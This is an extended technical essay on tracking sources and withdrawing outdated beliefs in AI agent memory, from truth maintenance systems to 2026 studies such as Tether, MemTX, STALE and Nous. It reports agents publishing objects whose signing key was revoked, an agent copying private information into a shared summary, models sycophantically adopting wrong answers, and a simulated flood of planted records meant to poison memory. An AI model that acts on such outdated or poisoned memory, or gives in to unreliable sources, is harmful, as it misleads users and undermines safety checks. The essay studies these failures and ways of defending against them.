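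In Hunter's method for changing trust and belief together, whenever trust changes, the agent returns to the beliefs it held before the reports and revises them by the reports from sources it now trusts. Deleting redundant reports would undermine this. If the investigator in the crowbar example had stored each statement as a separate note and applied Liberatore's theorem, Juan's denial would have made Alma's claim about the door redundant, and the investigator would have deleted her claim before coming to trust her.

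Yasser and Ismail, in *On the Joint Revision of Belief and Trust*, make the history part of the agent's state, alongside its beliefs and its trust in each source on each topic. The history is a set of pairs of a statement and its source. They argue that the agent needs it because one revision can lead to others. A new report may refute something a source said earlier, which lowers trust in the source and may then make the agent give up another belief that the new report was not about.

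The framework also allows forgetting, through a filter that determines which pairs enter the history. This creates a loophole, because one postulate lets a source gain trust from its own report if the agent has independent grounds for believing the report, and a belief with no recorded source counts as independent. Suppose the agent reads p in a wiki and believes it, but doesn't record where it came from. When the agent reads p in the wiki again, the postulate allows it to trust the wiki more, even though its belief in p came from the wiki in the first place.

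### Is keeping every reason clutter?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people shouldn't try to keep track of their reasons. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes the principle behind his argument, "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". Harman used it against the view that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and against foundations theories, which require a person to still have a reason for each belief. People forget most of their reasons, so such a theory would make them give up most of what they believe. Harman preferred a coherence theory, on which people should drop a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad.

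In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) describes the dispute between the two approaches as being about whether a belief's pedigree matters. It has to matter for an agent whose sources can lose credibility, even under Harman's rule. When the web page turns out to describe another project, the agent can conclude that its reasons for a belief were bad only if it knows that the page was one of them. An agent that has deleted its record of sources would satisfy the rule without ever giving up a belief.

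Harman's point about limited minds still holds, but it applies more to what an agent reads than to what it stores. A hundred reports a day, at 200 characters each, add up to about seven megabytes a year, which is easy to store but far too much to read before every decision. So the agent can keep old reports in an archive and open it only when its trust in a source changes.

An archive isn't always acceptable, because a user may want information erased. Deleting a redundant report doesn't erase the information, since the remaining reports still imply it. Liberatore mentions privacy as one application of the 2025 results for this reason.

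### What a compressed note has to keep

An agent can still save a good deal of space without an archive. If a source answers the same question twice, and the agent will always trust or distrust both answers together, it can drop the older one. If it trusts the source, the newer answer makes the older one redundant, and if it doesn't, neither answer counts. The agent needs to keep both answers if its trust depends on the date. For example, if someone tampered with the wiki on Tuesday, the agent may trust Monday's answer but not Wednesday's.

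For plain answers, the agent can usually keep only each source's latest answer to each question, even if it rejected that answer. With four sources and twenty questions, that is at most 80 answers, however often the sources repeat themselves. For each answer, the agent must also record when the fact held, when the source reported it, and whether the source got it from another source. A report that links two questions, such as "p if and only if s", has to stay whole. The agent also needs a running count of how often each source was right and wrong on each kind of question, since it can't calculate this from answers it has dropped. For conclusions it drew itself, the agent must record what it based them on.

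In the Postgres example, the compressed note would read "Postgres on Monday? User: yes, reported Monday. Wiki: no, reported Tuesday. Followed the wiki." If the wiki page turns out to describe another project, the agent can return to the user's answer even though it kept neither original message.

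## Withdrawing conclusions whose support has failed

Suppose an agent reads on a wiki page that a project uses Postgres. It concludes that the nightly backup needs Postgres's export tool, and therefore that the new backup server must have the tool installed. Weeks later it learns that the page describes another project. Its note about the backup server doesn't mention the page, so the agent can withdraw that conclusion only if it recorded what the conclusion was based on. Withdrawing a conclusion means no longer treating it as established, without concluding that it is false.

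### Keep the reasons, or keep what fits

Foundations and coherence theories differ on whether the agent should give up the conclusion. Under a foundations theory, the agent must remove the note about the backup server because it no longer has a reason to believe it, whereas a coherence theory allows the agent to keep the note because it still fits with the agent's other beliefs.

Doyle reports that Harman supported the coherence side with experiments in which people often kept beliefs after the original evidence had been destroyed. Gärdenfors argued that keeping track of where beliefs came from is "intellectually extremely costly" and that the effort is wasted because justifications are seldom withdrawn.

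Gärdenfors also argued that an agent doesn't need a separate record of reasons if it knows how firmly it holds each belief. Suppose you believe that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat when it rains, and that he is wearing it now. If you stop believing that it is raining, you also stop believing that he is wearing his hat, provided you held "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat" more firmly than "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat". You would hold the first more firmly if you thought rain was his only reason for wearing the hat. But reasons recovered in this way can be circular, with one belief counting as a reason for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first.

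Doyle replies that a program needn't copy human psychology, and that a foundations theory can include Harman's conservatism by treating the absence of a direct challenge to α as one more reason to believe it. He also disputes how much computation a foundations theory requires. When no reason depends on the absence of a belief, updating takes at worst time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs. But revising by firmness can take exponential time, even if the firmness ranking never changes.

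*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, so the practical question for an agent is which form is easier to keep up to date. Reasons are easier because each new inference already links a conclusion to its premises. Gärdenfors's claim that justifications seldom fail depends on the setting and is doubtful for software, where people revoke keys and retract releases. Recording reasons lets the agent find every belief that has lost one, though, as Doyle points out, the agent need not drop them all.

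### Labelling conclusions in or out

Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 keeps these records for a reasoning program. It labels each statement "in" if the program currently believes it and "out" if not. Out doesn't mean false. A reason has three parts, (I, O, c). The conclusion c holds if every statement on the in-list I is in and every statement on the out-list O is out. If N is the set of statements that are in, then:

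if I ⊆ N and O ∩ N = ∅, then c ∈ N.

Every statement that is in must also have a noncircular argument behind it, starting from reasons with an empty in-list. The agent's three conclusions form a chain with three links:

| Conclusion | In-list | Out-list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wiki page says Postgres | (none) | (none) |
| The project uses Postgres | The wiki page says Postgres | The page describes another project |
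| The backup needs the export tool | The project uses Postgres | (none) |
| The backup server needs the tool installed | The backup needs the export tool | (none) |

At first, "the page describes another project" is out, so all four conclusions are in. When the agent learns that the page does describe another project, the withdrawal goes as follows:

1. The agent adds "the page describes another project" as a premise, which makes it in.
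2. The reason for "the project uses Postgres" no longer applies, because a statement on its out-list is in. There is no other reason, so the conclusion goes out.
3. "The backup needs the export tool" loses its only reason and goes out.
4. "The backup server needs the tool installed" goes out for the same reason.

"The wiki page says Postgres" stays in because it is still true. The system also keeps all the reasons, so if the agent misread the page's title, the agent can remove the new premise, and the three conclusions come back without being worked out again.

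Suppose the user had also said that the project uses Postgres, and the agent recorded this as a second reason. The reason based on the wiki still fails at step 2, but the one based on the user's statement still applies, so the belief that the project uses Postgres stays in and the process stops there. This is correct only if the user's statement is independent of the wiki page. If the user got the information from that page, "the page describes another project" belongs on the out-list of the second reason too. Otherwise the agent would keep the conclusion because of a report copied from a page that no longer supports it.

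The ban on circular arguments matters for an agent that rereads its notes. Suppose the agent rereads its note about the backup server and records it as a reason to believe that the project uses Postgres. Each of the three conclusions now has a reason whose in-list members are all in. A program that checked only for such a reason would keep all three conclusions after the wiki's reason had failed. Doyle's system withdraws them because no argument for them starts outside the circle.

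The system labels statements without interpreting their content. Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explains that the system treats p and ¬p as unrelated unless a justification connects them, so the program has to declare that they conflict. A separate procedure then traces the conflict back to statements the program had assumed for lack of contrary evidence, and defeats one of them.

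Truth maintenance does not determine which source to trust. If the agent's rules are "believe the user unless the wiki is right" and "believe the wiki unless the user is right", two labellings satisfy them, one in which the agent believes the user and one in which it believes the wiki. Doyle's system tries to pick the labelling closest to the previous one, which favours whichever source the agent believed first. The agent still needs the rankings or weights from the earlier sections to settle a disagreement.

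### Sets of assumptions

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 stores, for each conclusion, every minimal set of assumptions that supports it. Let W be the assumption that the wiki page describes this project, U that the user knows which database the project uses, and M that the monitoring tool works.

| Conclusion | Sufficient sets of assumptions |
| --- | --- |
| The project uses Postgres | {W}, {U} |
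| The backup needs the export tool | {W}, {U} |
| The staging server is up | {M} |
| A test backup on staging needs the export tool and can start now | {W, M}, {U, M} |

The last conclusion depends on the two above it, so each of its sets combines one set from each of those two. The system then removes any set that contains a smaller one, and any set known to be contradictory. If W fails, the agent crosses out every set containing W. All four conclusions survive, because each still has a set left. If M fails, the last two are lost.

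The agent can also look up what it would believe if it trusted only the user, without relabelling anything. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

A plain list of origins is enough to prevent double counting, but not to decide when to withdraw a conclusion. For the last conclusion, the list would be "wiki, user, monitoring tool", which doesn't show that the agent needs the monitoring tool and either the wiki or the user.

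### The Recovery postulate

Truth maintenance restores a withdrawn conclusion when its reason returns. The AGM theory has a stronger requirement for contraction, the operation of giving up a belief. According to the Recovery postulate, if an agent gives up φ and then adds φ again, it gets back everything it believed before:

K ⊆ (K ÷ φ) + φ

Under the Recovery postulate, an agent that gives up a belief and then accepts it again regains every belief it lost along with it. This is sensible for someone who stops believing they have a dollar in their pocket and then finds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then says that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had a child. When a reliable source later says that she did have a child, Recovery requires the reader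 to believe in the son and the daughter again, although the only evidence for them was the novel.

The cause is a conditional that the reader never thought about. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son is also committed to "if she had a child, she had a son". Recovery holds only if the reader keeps this conditional when giving up "she had a child". Adding "she had a child" again then restores the belief that she had a son.

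An agent with records of reasons can see that the conditional also rested on the novel, and withdraw it. It then restores its belief in the son if the friend was wrong about the book, but not if another source confirms only that there was a child. Kumiho's designers, who built a memory system for agents, also reject Recovery.

Contracting a belief base, the finite list of stored statements, doesn't satisfy Recovery either, because the conditional was never on the list. But giving up the belief about Postgres would still leave in place a separately stored note such as "the backup server needs the tool installed". Pollock and Gillies argue more generally in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that a theory of revision has to take account of the arguments behind beliefs, not just the beliefs and their logical relations.

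### A failure announced at the root

Doyle's program supplied its reasons in a fixed format, but a language model agent has to extract them from conversations, and it reads only part of its memory at a time. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system called Tether for this situation and tested it on agents that publish software and other objects.

In one of their simulated histories, a library uses a model, and the model is signed with a key. The agent checks all three in the first session, they pass, and it stores the results. In session 23 the user mentions that the key has been revoked. In session 29 the user asks the agent to publish the library. The memory contains a true record that the library passed, but it would fail now, because an object passes only if its own check stands and everything it rests on passes:

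pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the objects that directly support v. The announcement mentions only the key and the request mentions only the library, so a search for notes about the library may return nothing about the key.

In that case, reasoning can't help. Suppose two memories differ only in whether they record the key's revocation. If the agent retrieves the same notes from both, it will make the same decision. That decision will be wrong for one of them, because the agent should publish if the key is still valid and refuse if it was revoked. The agent can only check again, which memory was supposed to make unnecessary. This argument doesn't apply if the retrieved notes mention the revocation, although the agent still has to connect it to the decision.

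Tether records what a verdict rests on when the agent reaches it, because that support is usually in view then. The model that writes the notes adds a field to each verdict, listing the exact versions of the objects the verdict derives from. Before each later request, an ordinary program follows these links, which the agent never sees, through the whole store. If anything a passing verdict rests on, directly or indirectly, has failed, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled.

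Tether also withdraws a verdict if the store contains a reference to a newer version of anything the verdict depends on. This is cautious, since the older version may be fine. The agent also has to repeat the check at every later request that relies on the verdict.

### What withdrawal saves

The main test had 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an object, spread across 60 simulated worlds covering software, research and manufacturing. In 1,364 of those decisions, something upstream of the object had failed. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna wrote the notes and made the decisions, with instructions to reuse whatever was already settled in memory.

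| Memory | Objects failing upstream that the agent published | Checks per object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| Withdraw every earlier verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| Separate facts, without links | 62% | 0.27 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because that memory differed from Tether only in the links and the withdrawals. With it, the agent published 55% of the objects one link from the failure and 71% of those three or more links away. When the agent relied on an outdated verdict and could see no note about the failed object, it published 645 of 657 objects. When it could see such a note, it still published 199 of 318. When both the writer and the agent could read the entire store, the overall rate was still 25%, down from 62%.

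Tether needed 37% fewer checks than checking everything would. The other memory systems were either less safe or saved little. Mem0 extracts and updates separate facts, and the agent often relied on outdated ones. A-Mem links related notes, and its notes named the failed object in over 99% of the affected cases, but the agent rechecked most objects anyway. Graphiti stores facts mainly as relations between two things. A revocation often involves only one thing, and 56 of 240 revocations left no fact about the revoked object.

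The bookkeeping added little overhead. Each link took about 80 bytes, and following the links took 0.07 milliseconds per request. The model that wrote the notes used 21% more tokens, which is the larger overhead but still far from the burden Gärdenfors feared.

Wang and colleagues also tried storing the withdrawals permanently instead of recalculating them for each request. Unsafe publication rose to 2.0%. The models that wrote later notes read the changed verdicts as if someone had reported them, and sometimes changed them back to "passed". It is safer to keep the original verdict and its links, and to work out whether it still stands for each request.

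Tether cannot represent a second, independent reason for a verdict. It withdraws a verdict if anything in its list fails, which is correct here because an object needs everything it rests on. If an agent used the same field for "the project uses Postgres", with the user and the wiki as alternative sources, it would withdraw the conclusion when either source failed, even if the other still supported it. The harm is limited, since the agent would check again rather than believe the opposite.

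### When the reasons go unrecorded

In the main test, the user said what an object rested on in the same session that the agent checked it. In a smaller test of 20 worlds, this information could come in a separate session.

| When the agent learned what the object rests on | Links recorded | Objects failing upstream that the agent published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
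| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

The writer now has the problem that Tether was meant to solve for the reader. When the information came first, the writer recorded all 274 links whose facts were among the notes it retrieved, but none of the 52 whose facts it had not retrieved. When the information came later, the writer had to add it to an old verdict and often failed to, even with that verdict in view. Attaching the links to the notes that state the relations would avoid this.

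Under these conditions, the agent published 2–3% of the failing objects with A-Mem and Graphiti, fewer than with Tether, because it rechecked nearly everything. When told to trust its memory, it published 37% with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, against 12% with Tether. An agent should check everything if its records are incomplete and even one mistake is unacceptable.

Tether also depends on the writer noticing the failure. With the weaker model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in both roles, the agent published 30% of the objects that failed upstream, compared with 78% without links. In about half of these cases a link was missing, and in the rest the writer hadn't recorded the failure. Wang and colleagues also replayed real security advisories for libraries in the Go programming language. When the user asked the agent to recheck the affected versions, Tether let through no object that failed upstream. When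 the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the agent published two thirds of the objects that the advisory directly affected.

### Withdrawn, but still useful

A fact that is no longer true may still be the right answer to a question about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, therefore replace in and out with four states:

- Active: the note can support current decisions.
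- Needs verification: it depends on something that has changed.
- Historical only: the agent keeps it mainly for questions about the past.
- Superseded: newer evidence has replaced it.

Suppose an agent has noted that a hotel has rooms, concluded that it is a good choice, and planned a trip around it. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out. The note about rooms is now superseded, the conclusion needs verification, and the plan is kept only as a historical record. A note about a similar hotel stays active because it doesn't depend on the note about rooms.

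Each of the test's 100 cases had one question about the present, one about the past, and one with an outdated assumption built in. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, and the best alternative, a version of A-Mem, answered 90% correctly. A method that overwrote old notes got only 42% of the questions about the past right.

These results are weak evidence about the value of tracing dependencies. Human-designed annotations supplied the dependency graph, so PACMI didn't have to find the links that Tether's writer often missed. Each case had only six old notes, and the agent could see five notes at once. Without propagation through the graph, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The new evidence was in view for 98.7% of the questions, so the agent could usually notice the change without propagation. In Tether's test, the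 evidence was often out of view, and propagation made a large difference.

### Acting before the withdrawal

Withdrawing a belief doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it. If a faulty tool reports that an order qualifies for a refund and the agent pays, correcting the agent's note won't return the money. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a solution from databases, where a program can prepare a change without making it final.

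In MemTX, a new note starts as tentative. Before it becomes a committed belief, a program checks whether:

1. the writer is confident enough or the source has enough authority;
2. the note applies at the current time;
3. it conflicts with an existing note about the same thing;
4. anything it was derived from is being withdrawn.

If equally authoritative sources still conflict, the system sets the note aside for the user. While tentative notes are pending, it blocks actions the agent can't reverse, such as refunds and emails.

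If a committed belief fails, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and sets summaries aside to be rebuilt from the sources that remain. It logs reversible actions as needing to be undone and irreversible ones as having already taken effect. Unlike Doyle's system, it revokes a derived belief even if another source supports it, so the agent has to establish that belief again.

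Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 tasks, using five models. MemTX ranked first with four of the models. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, it succeeded on 75.6% of tasks, statistically tied with an alternative that also withdrew derived notes and succeeded on 77.8%. In a separate test of 24 refund cases, MemTX was the only method under which no model took a harmful action. When MemTX was changed so that it no longer withdrew derived notes, its success rate on the main tasks fell by about eleven percentage points.

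MemTX can make repairs only where the agent has recorded where its information came from. In one set of harder cases, the agent, GPT-5.5, copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method, including MemTX, failed every case. The agent had not declared the information's source, so there was no link to check.

### Noticing that something has failed

All these systems need someone or something to recognise that a premise no longer holds. People often don't announce this. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions having broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant shouldn't suggest a bike ride when it next plans the commute.

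Their test has 400 such pairs of messages, hidden in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half, both messages concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the change affects a different fact, as with the broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got these results:

| What the question tests | Same fact | Different fact |
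| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked directly, does the model see that the old fact no longer holds? | 92% | 69% |
| Does it reject a question that assumes the old fact? | 30% | 14% |
| Does it use the new situation without a reminder? | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2%. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the low scores in the second row suggest that asking a model whether a fact is outdated is not a sufficient test, because the model may answer correctly and yet go along with the same fact when the user takes it for granted.

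The memory system LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but even when it did, 56% of the answers were wrong. While building its memory, LightMem often found the old note when the new one arrived, but it classified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update.

Some of the test's conflicts are less certain than its scoring implies. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the answer scored as correct is that the user no longer lives there. But the user could be travelling, so an agent would do better to mark the old note as needing verification and ask the user.

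Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that looks for affected notes whenever new information arrives. It searches related topics as well as the one that changed, so news of a move leads it to check notes about commuting. It then keeps, retires or replaces each old note, or marks the current answer as unknown. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, CUPMem raised the average score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and questions with a false assumption. When the question gave no hint that anything had changed, CUPMem used the new situation in only 32% of the same-fact cases and 43% of the others.

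## Whether source labels are heeded, and whether they can be faked

Most of the methods described so far depend on the agent recording where its information came from. A source label improves the agent's beliefs only if the model that rereads the note gives the label some weight, the label correlates with accuracy, and whoever supplied the information cannot choose the label. Meeting only one of these conditions can do harm. For example, a model that accepts anything marked "official" is easier to mislead than one that ignores labels.

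### Recognising the better source without using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which two sources disagree about a fact. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The model had to choose which claim to support. In a matched version, the two sources' histories were swapped and nothing else changed. In a separate request, the model had to name the source with the better history.

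By Bayes' rule, the better source multiplies the odds of its claim by 7, and the other leaves the odds unchanged. A model that uses the histories should therefore change sides whenever the sources exchange them, which would be an effect of 100 percentage points. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Named the better source | Effect of exchanging the histories | Effect of separate rather than shared evidence |
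| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

The last column compares reports that go back to separate observations with reports that go back to a single one. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to this difference but barely to the histories, while GPT-6 Sol did the reverse. But in a simpler comparison, with two speakers on the same side, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 points when the speakers had separate evidence. A model's sensitivity to sources therefore depends on the kind of source information and on the setting.

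Some models' choices also depended on features that carry no information. Changing the order of the reports in the text moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while swapping the histories moved them by less than 1 point.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use what they could already recognise. When the prompt restated the facts about each source just before the decision, the effect of exchanging histories rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source made no clear further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. A program that retrieves notes can apply this by placing each source's track record and a rule for using it next to the notes.

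### The same claim from different sources

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model could otherwise answer correctly and added a sentence supporting a particular wrong answer, varying only the sentence's stated source. In four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, an expert or a textbook had far more effect than the user, and the user had somewhat more effect than an unnamed acquaintance. Models also adopted the wrong answer more often when the source's stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 50% or 20%.

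A further comparison included questions that the models had first answered incorrectly and for which the source suggested the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. The trustworthy source raised the odds of adoption about 14-fold for Sonnet 5 but only 1.4-fold for Opus 5, so Opus 5 changed its answers less often and also distinguished less between the sources. Measuring only how often a model gives in to the user would make Opus 5 look safer and miss this weaker sensitivity to the source.

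Instructions not to give in to the user had a similar side effect, making models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported giving in to the user from open models, and this also made such corrections less effective. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think that training could separate giving in to the user from accepting what a source says. Removing an internal signal linked to named sources reduced agreement with wrong sources in retrieved documents by 23 to 31 points across four model families, while removing the signal linked to the user had a smaller effect.

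More weight for better sources isn't yet the right amount of weight. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the amount in very small models, using questions with four options. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

3r / (1 − r)

Guo and colleagues measured how much a source's hint multiplied the odds a model gave to the suggested answer. A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its hint should leave the odds unchanged. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should make the multiplier 361 times as large, but it became only about 4 times as large in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 times as large in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source had an accuracy of zero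 or was a malicious actor. A hint from the user's dog typically multiplied the odds by 7 or more. Warnings not to trust a retrieved passage weakened its effect but didn't remove it. Larger models may do better, but the study did not test any.

Real sources add another difficulty, because the model has to have learned their reputations. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a number, such as a country's pupil-to-teacher ratio in a given year. They then told the model that a particular news site gave a figure that was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. Across about 670,000 trials with 132 real sites, the size of the model's revision correlated at only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. In 22% of trials, a model that was already wrong moved further from the truth, and it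 moved closer about as often.

When prompted to rate each site first, the models gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with published reliability scores, and their revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore misjudged many sites and then only partly followed their own judgements. Current models may do better, since the newest in the test included GPT-5, but newer and larger models in the test were no better at weighing sources than older and smaller ones.

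Sources had much more influence in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, probably because those prompts described the source as an expert or stated its accuracy. This suggests that a note should give the source's track record as well as its name.

Repetition can also outweigh a label. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 older open models conflicting tables about invented people, places and products. Most models preferred a government agency or a newspaper to a private person or a social media account. But when the table from one social media account appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. When two accounts were listed above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points. The models were double counting, reacting to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Telling the models to disregard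 repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original preference. A memory system can avoid much of the problem by showing the model one copy of each record, with its sources listed.

Models show the same weakness when choosing an action, giving considerable weight to statements explicitly marked as untrusted. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) changed only the marker on a statement, from trusted to untrusted, in prompts for four models. A competing statement divided the odds of the intended action by about 8 when marked trusted and by about 3 when marked untrusted.

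### When a source writes its own credentials

A model may give weight to signs of reliability that the source itself controls. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models combined four conflicting estimates from a workplace chat. One source disagreed with the rest and described a plausible method, backed by statistics that were either valid or impossible, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample size. The impossible statistics gave the source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did.

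When the models reviewed the claim alone, they nearly always identified the impossible margin of error, though they usually missed a flaw in a marketing example. They didn't scrutinize claims as closely when combining sources. Some noted in their reasoning that the figure looked suspicious but still gave the source a lot of weight.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that telling models what to check only makes them more sceptical of everything. But in their figures for two models, a checklist reduced the weight given to the source more when the statistics were impossible than when they were valid. For Opus 4.5, the weight fell from 0.67 to 0.28 with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 0.48 to 0.26 with impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 with valid ones. However, the checklist named the exact flaws in advance, which a real agent could rarely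 do.

Shapira and colleagues found that a wrong answer had a strong effect when a lookup tool returned it, and for most models the effect was almost as strong when the user merely said that a tool had returned it. An agent that copies such a report into its notes as "tool result" would make this confusion between user and tool permanent.

### When weighting by reliability helps

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests what a label is worth to a memory that does the weighing itself, instead of leaving it to the model that reads the notes. The system, Nous, stores a probability distribution for each attribute, such as the database a project uses. A report with reliability r has probability r if the value it gives is true, and the remaining probability is shared equally among the reports of the other values. With n possible values, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds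 of the reported value against any other value by

m = r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

With four values, this is Guo and colleagues' formula.

The calculation made no useful difference on ordinary questions about long conversations. Singh used 385 questions from LoCoMo, a standard test, to compare Nous with a version that always kept the newest value. A judge model accepted 69.6% of Nous's answers and 72.5% of the simpler version's. On a stricter measure of word overlap, Nous scored 36.8 and the simpler version 36.3.

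Singh gives two reasons. Few of the questions involved contradictory reports, and Nous gave every report the same reliability, so it could not favor better sources. In a simulation with contradictory reports, Nous scored 67% with equal reliabilities, while simply keeping the newest value scored 74%. When each report carried its source's true reliability, Nous scored 100%.

A real agent doesn't know the true reliabilities, so Singh had a model estimate them from the wording. Hedges such as "I think" lowered the estimate and definite statements raised it. Confidently worded statements received an average reliability of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. Singh then tested 60 invented scenarios of five kinds, in which several statements describe an attribute and the system must give its current value:

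| Kind of scenario | Nous with reliability | Newest value | Most frequent value | Model reading every statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable fact among false reports | 100% | 42% | 100% | 75% |
| Reliable and unreliable reports conflict | 100% | 25% | 0% | 83% |
| Clear change | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| True reports hedged, false ones confident | 0% | 42% | 50% | 17% |

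On the first four kinds of scenario, Nous averaged 100%, against 67% for choosing the newest value and 90% for a model that read every statement. Singh wrote these scenarios so that confident statements were true, so the results show that the calculation works when its inputs are good, but not how often confident people are right. In the last row, where confidence is misleading, Nous got nothing right. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' experiment with self-written records, origin marks consistently helped only when they indicated which records were true.

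### Capping trust by channel

Anyone who can write a report can also make it sound certain. False statements in confident wording received an average reliability of 0.96 from Singh's estimator. Singh therefore capped each report's reliability according to the channel it arrived through, such as the user, a tool or the web:

r = min(channel cap, reliability estimated from wording)

Confident wording can no longer raise a report above its channel's cap, though hedging can still lower it.

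In a simulation, four trusted records supported the true value, and between 1 and 50 planted records supported a false one through a channel with a cap of 0.2. With the cap, the false value never won. One planted record was enough for it to win if the system kept the newest value, and ten were enough if the system followed the majority. One was also enough when Nous relied on wording alone. With two possible values, the formula gives that last result only if each trusted record had a reliability below about 0.69. Otherwise, the program must have favoured new records in some way that the formula doesn't show.

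The cap stops the flood because, when there are two possible values, a report with reliability 0.2 divides the odds of its own claim by four. Each false record therefore makes the agent more confident in the true value.

The weight of planted records adds up only if the cap is above 0.5, the neutral point for two values. With a cap of 0.55, 44 planted records would outweigh four trusted ones with a reliability of 0.9. This fits Singh's finding that the protection holds at caps up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

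A report is neutral, with a multiplier of 1, when r = 1/n, where n is the number of possible values. With five values, a cap of 0.2 makes reports neutral. With ten, a realistic number for the choice of database, each report at that cap multiplies the odds of its claim by 2.25, and 22 planted records would outweigh the four trusted ones. A fixed cap of 0.2 therefore protects the agent on a yes-or-no question but not on one with many possible answers.

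Caps also reduce accuracy when the capped source is honest. When true corrections arrived through a channel with a cap of 0.3, Nous's average accuracy on the contradictory scenarios fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% where conflicts were sparse and 21% where there were many false reports. This is partly because, with two values and a cap of 0.3, the multiplier makes each true correction cut the odds of the true value by more than half, so repeating a correction lowers them further.

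### Treating a channel as one witness

In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a source either knows the answer or guesses, so a report never counts against its own claim. If a channel knows the answer with probability 0.2 and otherwise picks one of two values at random, a report multiplies the odds of its claim by 1.5. A flood of records can still inflate the odds, because each one multiplies them by 1.5 again if the agent treats it as a separate witness. The agent also has to treat all the records from the channel as one witness.

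Suppose four trusted records with a reliability of 0.9 support Postgres, on a question with two possible values and even starting odds. Together they put the odds of Postgres at 6,561 to 1. The table shows the odds after planted records deny it:

| How the agent treats the weak channel | After 1 planted record | After 50 planted records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability 0.2, each record separate | 26,244 to 1 for Postgres | About 8 × 10³³ to 1 for Postgres |
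| Knows or guesses, each record separate | 4,374 to 1 for Postgres | About 97,000 to 1 against Postgres |
| Knows or guesses, all records one witness | 4,374 to 1 for Postgres | 4,374 to 1 for Postgres |

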